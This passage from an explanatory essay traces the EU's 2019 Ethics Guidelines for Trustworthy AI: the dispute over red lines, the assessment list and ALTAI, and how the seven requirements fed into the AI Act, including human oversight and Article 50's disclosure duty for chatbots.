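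Human-in-command is the closest of the three forms to the EGE's principle of autonomy, which protects the choice of whether, when and how to delegate a decision. They differ in who makes that choice, since in the hospital the board is in command and the patient may have no say. The definitions also do not solve the crumple zone problem, because the experts did not specify how much time or information an overseer needs. A caseworker who has two minutes for each file and is given no reasons for the software's suggestion would still count as being in the loop.

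### The critical concerns in the Draft and the final text

The seven requirements apply to systems that an organisation has decided to build, but some uses of AI raise the question of whether anyone should build them at all. One is social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour. The EGE wrote that such schemes violate equality and freedom in the same way as caste systems, because they construct “different kinds of people” where there are only people with different properties. It also insisted on human control of autonomous weapons, though it did not itself call for a ban.

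The experts dealt with these uses in the Draft under the heading “Critical concerns raised by AI”, at the end of the chapter on principles. They admitted that they had not agreed on how serious the concerns were, and asked the public for comments. The list had five entries:

- identification of people without their consent, for instance by face recognition
- covert AI systems, which people may mistake for human beings
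- large-scale scoring of citizens “in deviation of Fundamental Rights”
- lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control
- potential longer-term concerns.

The last and most disputed entry covered artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The experts thought these developments might be very unlikely but could do great harm. A conscious machine might be able to suffer, and there might be many copies of it. An AI that keeps designing more powerful successors might lose even carefully built-in values, since nothing would guarantee that they survive each redesign.

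In the final text, the concerns moved to a closing section after the assessment list, where they follow examples of what AI can do for the climate, health and education. The notes about disagreement are gone. The individual entries did not all change in the same way.

The experts dropped the default assumption that a person has not consented to being identified. However, they now wrote that existing law must clearly warrant the use of identification technology, whereas in the Draft the protection of “core values” could also have justified it. They became stricter on scoring. The warning now covers private companies as well as public authorities, any scoring needs a clear justification, and people who cannot opt out must be able to challenge their scores. They removed a remark that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children, and kept their support for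 the European Parliament's call for a binding common position on such weapons. The section still does not rule out any of these uses.

The section on longer-term concerns shrank the most. Smuha reports that public comments were as divided as the group itself, which was still arguing about the matter at its last meeting, on 18 and 19 March 2019. Nearly everyone accepted that long-term risks deserve attention, but they disagreed over whether artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents are such risks. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. A short paragraph recommending regular assessments of these topics remains under the old heading, although Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely. The paragraph mentions artificial general intelligence only in a footnote, as something that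 some consider a long-term concern and many others believe to be unrealistic.

### The dispute over red lines

The best-known attack on the Guidelines came from a member of the group, the Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger. His article *Ethics washing made in Europe* appeared in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, just after the Guidelines came out. Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on their subject. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. He repeated the charge later that month in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), and urged universities to take over the debate from the industry.

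Metzinger also called “trustworthy AI” “conceptual nonsense”, because only people can be trustworthy, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Others had made this point in the consultation, and Smuha notes that the experts added a paragraph explaining that the term also covers the people and organisations behind a system. That answers the objection to the word, but not Metzinger's suspicion that its real purpose was to develop a market.

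His more serious charge was that the group had left out red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had been asked to define them. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, the automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pressed to have the term “red lines” removed from the whole document, and the word “non-negotiable” was also removed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, as a driving force. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

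In the Draft of 18 December 2018, the section was already titled “Critical concerns raised by AI” and did not mention red lines. Klöver and Fanta point to the final version as the one without red lines, which gives the impression that the term was dropped later than it was. The first four entries in the Draft's section match the four areas they list, so the group had by then kept the topics but given up the idea of prohibiting them. The consultation had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused this change, and the public never had the chance to comment on a list of red lines.

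The day after publication, the mathematician Haggstrom (2019) backed Metzinger in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Haggstrom had helped Metzinger draft some passages towards the end of the group's work, none of which made it into the final version. This confirms that Metzinger also lost arguments in the last phase, but Haggstrom does not say what the passages were about or who rejected them.

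Smuha defends the group by saying that its divisions often did not fall between industry and the other members. This holds up well for artificial general intelligence, since Dignum and Floridi are both academics. It is less convincing for the red lines, which she does not give as an example. Metzinger and Pachl both blamed industry for the change to the red lines, and the lobbyist Pachl named did not deny it. However, both accusers were on the losing side, and the business members did not all agree, since one of the two people who wrote the red lines worked for a company. Most likely, pressure from industry turned the prohibitions into concerns, with support from other members who wanted a more positive document.

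### Scoring and weapons in the June 2019 recommendations

Metzinger thought that only the next European Commission could now realistically draw convincing red lines. Less than three months later, on 26 June, his own group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It asked the Commission to draw at least one red line, a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum and other members of the group founded, lists this ban first among the highlights in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Dignum's resistance to the passage on long-term risks therefore evidently did not extend to bans in general.

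The experts were also firmer on surveillance. They wrote that governments might be tempted to secure society with a pervasive AI surveillance system, and that this “would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels” (quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance*, 2019). They asked governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, and also wanted to curb commercial surveillance.

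Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group spoke out against lethal weapons systems. IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* is more cautious. It says the experts flagged lethal autonomous weapons and tools for cyber-attacks as harmful to people and society, and proposed sorting AI into risk classes so that regulation would match the danger. The explicit call for a ban applied to scoring rather than weapons. Smuha adds that the group wanted the EU to explore binding rules for all the critical concerns in the Guidelines.

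Klöver and Fanta had reported in April that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been on opposite sides over the red lines, were jointly drafting these recommendations, and that Pachl expected a difficult negotiation. The recommendations included a ban on scoring, which suggests that the resistance to prohibitions in the first report was partly due to the kind of document it was. Companies had reason to keep prohibitions out of a code they were supposed to sign up to themselves. They had less reason to object when the group was only advising lawmakers to ban something few companies wanted to do.

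In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now welcomed the ban, the call for tighter limits on biometric technology and the request for specific criteria for red lines, but criticised the recommendations for aiming above all to spread AI as fast as possible, at the expense of precautions. The Commission acted more slowly than some of its advisers had hoped. Many members of the group were disappointed when it published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, in which two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

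## The assessment list, its trial and its later use

The seven requirements leave much to interpretation. A project team may accept that people must oversee its system and still not know whether its planned oversight is enough. In Chapter III of the Guidelines, the expert group therefore broke each requirement down into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The EGE statement has no such tool. In discussing data protection, the EGE called for “exact criteria” and for mechanisms to ensure ethical development and use, but it did not propose any.

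### How the 2019 list works

The developers and deployers of a system fill in the list themselves, and nobody outside the organisation has to check their answers. The experts did not want engineers to do this alone, so they suggested roles for the board, the legal department, quality control, human resources, purchasing staff and the people who work with the system every day.

The questions follow the requirements and their sub-headings in order. Under human oversight, the experts asked whether the system has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely, and whether stopping it hands control to a person. Under resilience to attack, they asked which kinds of attack the organisation had considered. Under communication, they asked whether users learn that they are dealing with a machine, and also “Did you label your AI system as such?” Many of the questions begin with “Did you”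 and so concern what the organisation has done more than how well the system performs. For example, a firm can truthfully answer yes to a question about testing for bias even if it tested only once and did so badly.

Each organisation has to adapt the list to its system because, as the experts explained in the Draft, software that recommends songs does not raise the same problems as software that recommends a critical medical treatment. A music service can deal with the questions on fallback plans in a few minutes, whereas a hospital would have to add its own questions, for instance on how doctors find out about errors. The experts also warned that no list could be exhaustive and that the exercise was “not about ticking boxes”.

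The assessment list has no score or pass mark, so two hospitals could apply it to the same diagnostic tool and reach opposite decisions without either having misused it. The list also does not show an organisation whether its system is legal. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains that the Guidelines contain no advice on complying with existing law, and that neither they nor the list create rights or obligations towards third parties. For example, a loan applicant does not gain a claim against a bank just because the bank skipped a question.

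### The trial of 2019

The expert group had doubts about releasing the list in April 2019. According to Smuha, the members had planned to test it on a few real uses first. The Draft named four: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The deadline left no time for this. The members could agree on principles and requirements for all AI systems, but they did not believe that one set of questions would suit every system. They therefore proposed a trial to the Commission, which gave them until 2020 to improve the list.

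The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could fill in an online survey, send comments and examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, or give in-depth interviews about the problems of their sector. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest when it opened, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the European Commission reported that over 350 organisations had tested the list and sent feedback. All of them had volunteered, so the results mainly reflect the experience of organisations already interested in the subject.

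Their comments pointed to four areas for improvement, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and best practices. In the White Paper, the Commission also concluded from the trial that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no legislation specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. The trial of a voluntary tool thus gave the Commission an argument for binding rules, and it went on to make the case for a European regulatory framework. It also suggested turning the list into a "curriculum" for training developers.

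### What ALTAI changed

On 17 July 2020 the expert group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and as a prototype web tool. The experts kept the seven requirements but shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and made the wording consistent. They used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently, and marked more clearly which questions concern legal obligations and which are recommendations. Users can skip questions that do not apply to them. ALTAI is meant for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems.

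Wahl (2020) notes in *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist* that a multidisciplinary team should complete the assessment list. The team might include developers, data scientists, purchasing and legal staff, managers, and the employees who will work with the system.

The experts also moved the assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights to the front. In 2019 it was an item under the first requirement, but in ALTAI an organisation should carry it out before starting the list. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* offers sample questions on discrimination, children, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. Some are more useful than others. Hardly any company will answer no to "Does the AI system respect the rights of the child". The follow-up question, on whether it has a process to test and monitor for harm to children, is more useful because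 a team can check whether such a process exists.

ALTAI remained voluntary. In the Draft, the experts had promised a mechanism for organisations to formally endorse the Guidelines, but Inside Privacy noted in July 2020 that there was still no self-certification scheme or similar framework for companies to signal that they followed ALTAI. This removed a commercial reason to use the list, but it also prevented companies from advertising with a badge based on unverified answers.

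One of the early applications of ALTAI was to a driver-assistance system for cars that relied on machine learning and was still in development. Markus Borg and colleagues described it in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021). They found most of the list applicable but could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency. They also concluded that a supplier cannot address the larger social and environmental questions alone. They asked for versions suited to different industries and stages of a system's life, and for less repetition, which the experts had already tried to reduce after the trial. This is a single case, in which the developers assessed their own project, so it is better evidence of whether engineers can use ALTAI than of whether it makes a system safer.

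Advice about the EU's later AI legislation also mentions ALTAI, and sometimes overstates what it can do. *Self-identification of AI*, an online guide for practitioners, suggests using ALTAI to assess a system's level of risk. The list can help a team find risks, but the answers do not determine which of the AI Act's risk categories a system belongs to, because the experts finished the list nine months before the Commission proposed the Act.

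### Ethics washing and the split between law and ethics

Many commenters on the Draft complained that it mixed up ethics and law. Smuha reports their concern that this would at best confuse readers and at worst encourage “ethics washing”, the delaying tactic that Metzinger later denounced.

The commenters' criticism had some basis in the text. The Draft gave trustworthy AI two components, “ethical purpose” and technical robustness, and placed obeying the law under ethical purpose. A company could therefore have presented its compliance with data protection law, which was already mandatory, as a sign of good character. The Draft was also unclear about fundamental rights, treating them sometimes as moral entitlements and sometimes as rights that people can enforce in court.

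The group responded by setting up a small legal task force to review the document. In the final version, “lawful” and “ethical” are separate components alongside “robust”, and a system must meet all three to count as trustworthy. The experts also stressed that the Guidelines are not meant to replace or discourage any current or future regulation. That sentence was already in the Draft, so the new definition was the more important change.

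The experts made lawfulness a condition of trustworthy AI but gave no guidance on it, so an organisation can answer every question in the list conscientiously and still run an illegal system. This is a minor inconvenience for a large company with a legal department, but a small firm may well assume that a long official checklist covers all its duties, despite the notice at the front.

Smuha points to the group's non-binding mandate. She also accuses the critics of the same confusion they complained about, because ethics and law serve different purposes and neither can replace the other. She points out that many EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its review of some of them, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office.

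This defence is stronger for the expert group than for the Commission, which had chosen to start with a voluntary code. Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019, and in her first 100 days the Commission published the White Paper, a consultation document. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than six years after the EGE asked whether Europe needed new legal instruments.

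The Guidelines probably did not cause much of this delay. The Commission published the White Paper five months before the experts finished ALTAI, so it did not wait for the voluntary tool before considering a law. When ALTAI came out, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that the experts' input would feed into the Commission's work on a regulatory framework, along with more than 1,200 contributions to the public consultation (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The charge that ethics would replace law turned out to be wrong, but the weaker charge that it delayed law is harder to dismiss. If the Commission had begun drafting legislation in 2018, as it could have, binding rules might have arrived a year or two earlier, though the Commission would have had less evidence of where existing law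 fell short.

### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the courts, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act also bans a few practices, including social scoring.

The legislators acknowledged the Guidelines in recital 27, part of the preamble that gives the reasons for the law. They listed the seven requirements but called them “non-binding ethical principles”, a label that better fits the Guidelines' four principles. According to the recital, people should apply the seven requirements where possible when designing and using AI models, and codes of conduct should in any case use them as a basis. Article 95 provides for these codes, which are voluntary and may cover any AI system. It lists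 elements of the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI among their possible contents.

Much of the substance became binding by another route, as the following comparison of the Guidelines with the Act's main provisions shows.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Related duties for high-risk systems | What remains largely voluntary or falls under other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that allows effective oversight; competent overseers; a rights impact assessment by some deployers | Rights impact assessments by everyone else |
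| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Applying these standards to systems with lower risk |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and governance of training, validation and test data | Privacy, mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Automatic logs; instructions for deployers; an explanation of certain individual decisions | Openness about business models |
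| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examination of data for bias; accessibility | Diverse teams; consultation of the people affected |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No general duty | Energy use; effects on society and democracy |
| Accountability | Technical documentation; quality management; a conformity assessment before sale | Independent audits where the provider may assess itself |

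Most of the requirements that became law are ones an inspector can check from documents or tests. Societal and environmental wellbeing is the only requirement that produced no general duty for high-risk systems.

The legislators were more exact about human oversight than the experts, and they partly guarded against the "moral crumple zone" that the EGE had warned about. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A caseworker who gets no explanation of a recommendation would have a good argument that these conditions are not met. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a deployer could still undermine oversight by overloading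 staff.

The rights impact assessment also became a duty, but for a smaller group. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers must carry one out before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. In the Guidelines, the experts had wanted the assessment to come before development, when changing or abandoning a system is cheaper. The Act also tells the Commission's AI Office to prepare a template questionnaire, so organisations will again answer a list of questions about themselves. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the duty to a simple checklist “inherently dangerous”. It argues that the assessment must inform the decision to use a system, not just justify it afterwards.

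The Draft spoke of trustworthy AI “made in Europe”, but this changed after commenters in the consultation objected that the rules should protect people in Europe wherever a system comes from. The Act likewise covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. Vranesevic Grbic (2026), in *The Impact of the EU AI Act*, therefore advises New York lawyers with international clients to pay close attention to such rules.

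Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards companies need were late.

### One rule from the EGE statement to Article 50

The rule that people should know when they are dealing with a machine appears at every stage. The EGE derived it from human dignity. It argued that dignity depends partly on our relations with others, so we have to know whether we are dealing with a person. It wanted limits on passing machines off as human, and it wanted people to keep the right to give certain tasks to a human being.

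In the Draft, the rule appeared under "Covert AI systems", one of the critical concerns. The experts gave a different main reason for it, that those who control AI could otherwise manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. They made developers and deployers responsible for telling people, or at least for enabling them to ask and get a reliable answer. They also noted that the line between human and machine is not always clear, as when AI filters a human voice.

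The final Guidelines placed the rule in the transparency requirement, under communication, and kept covert AI among the critical concerns. The experts described the rule as a right and paired it with the option of dealing with a human instead. In the assessment list, this became the question about labelling, and ALTAI kept a similar question for chatbots and other interactive systems.

The Commission took up the rule in the White Paper and added an exception for cases where it is immediately obvious that one is dealing with AI. Both are now in Article 50 of the Act, which covers interactive systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers that fail to do so risk a fine of up to €15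 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. A second exception covers systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime, so the police may in some cases use a chatbot that poses as a person.

Official guidance on Article 50 also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf and which the Act does not mention by name. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the duty extends to agents that can interact with a person while working, for example when they schedule appointments or handle correspondence. Communication purely between machines is exempt unless it is part of a chain that ends with a person.

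The legal duty under Article 50 is firmer than anything in the Guidelines, but it only requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine. It doesn't give a caller who learns this the right to speak to a person instead.
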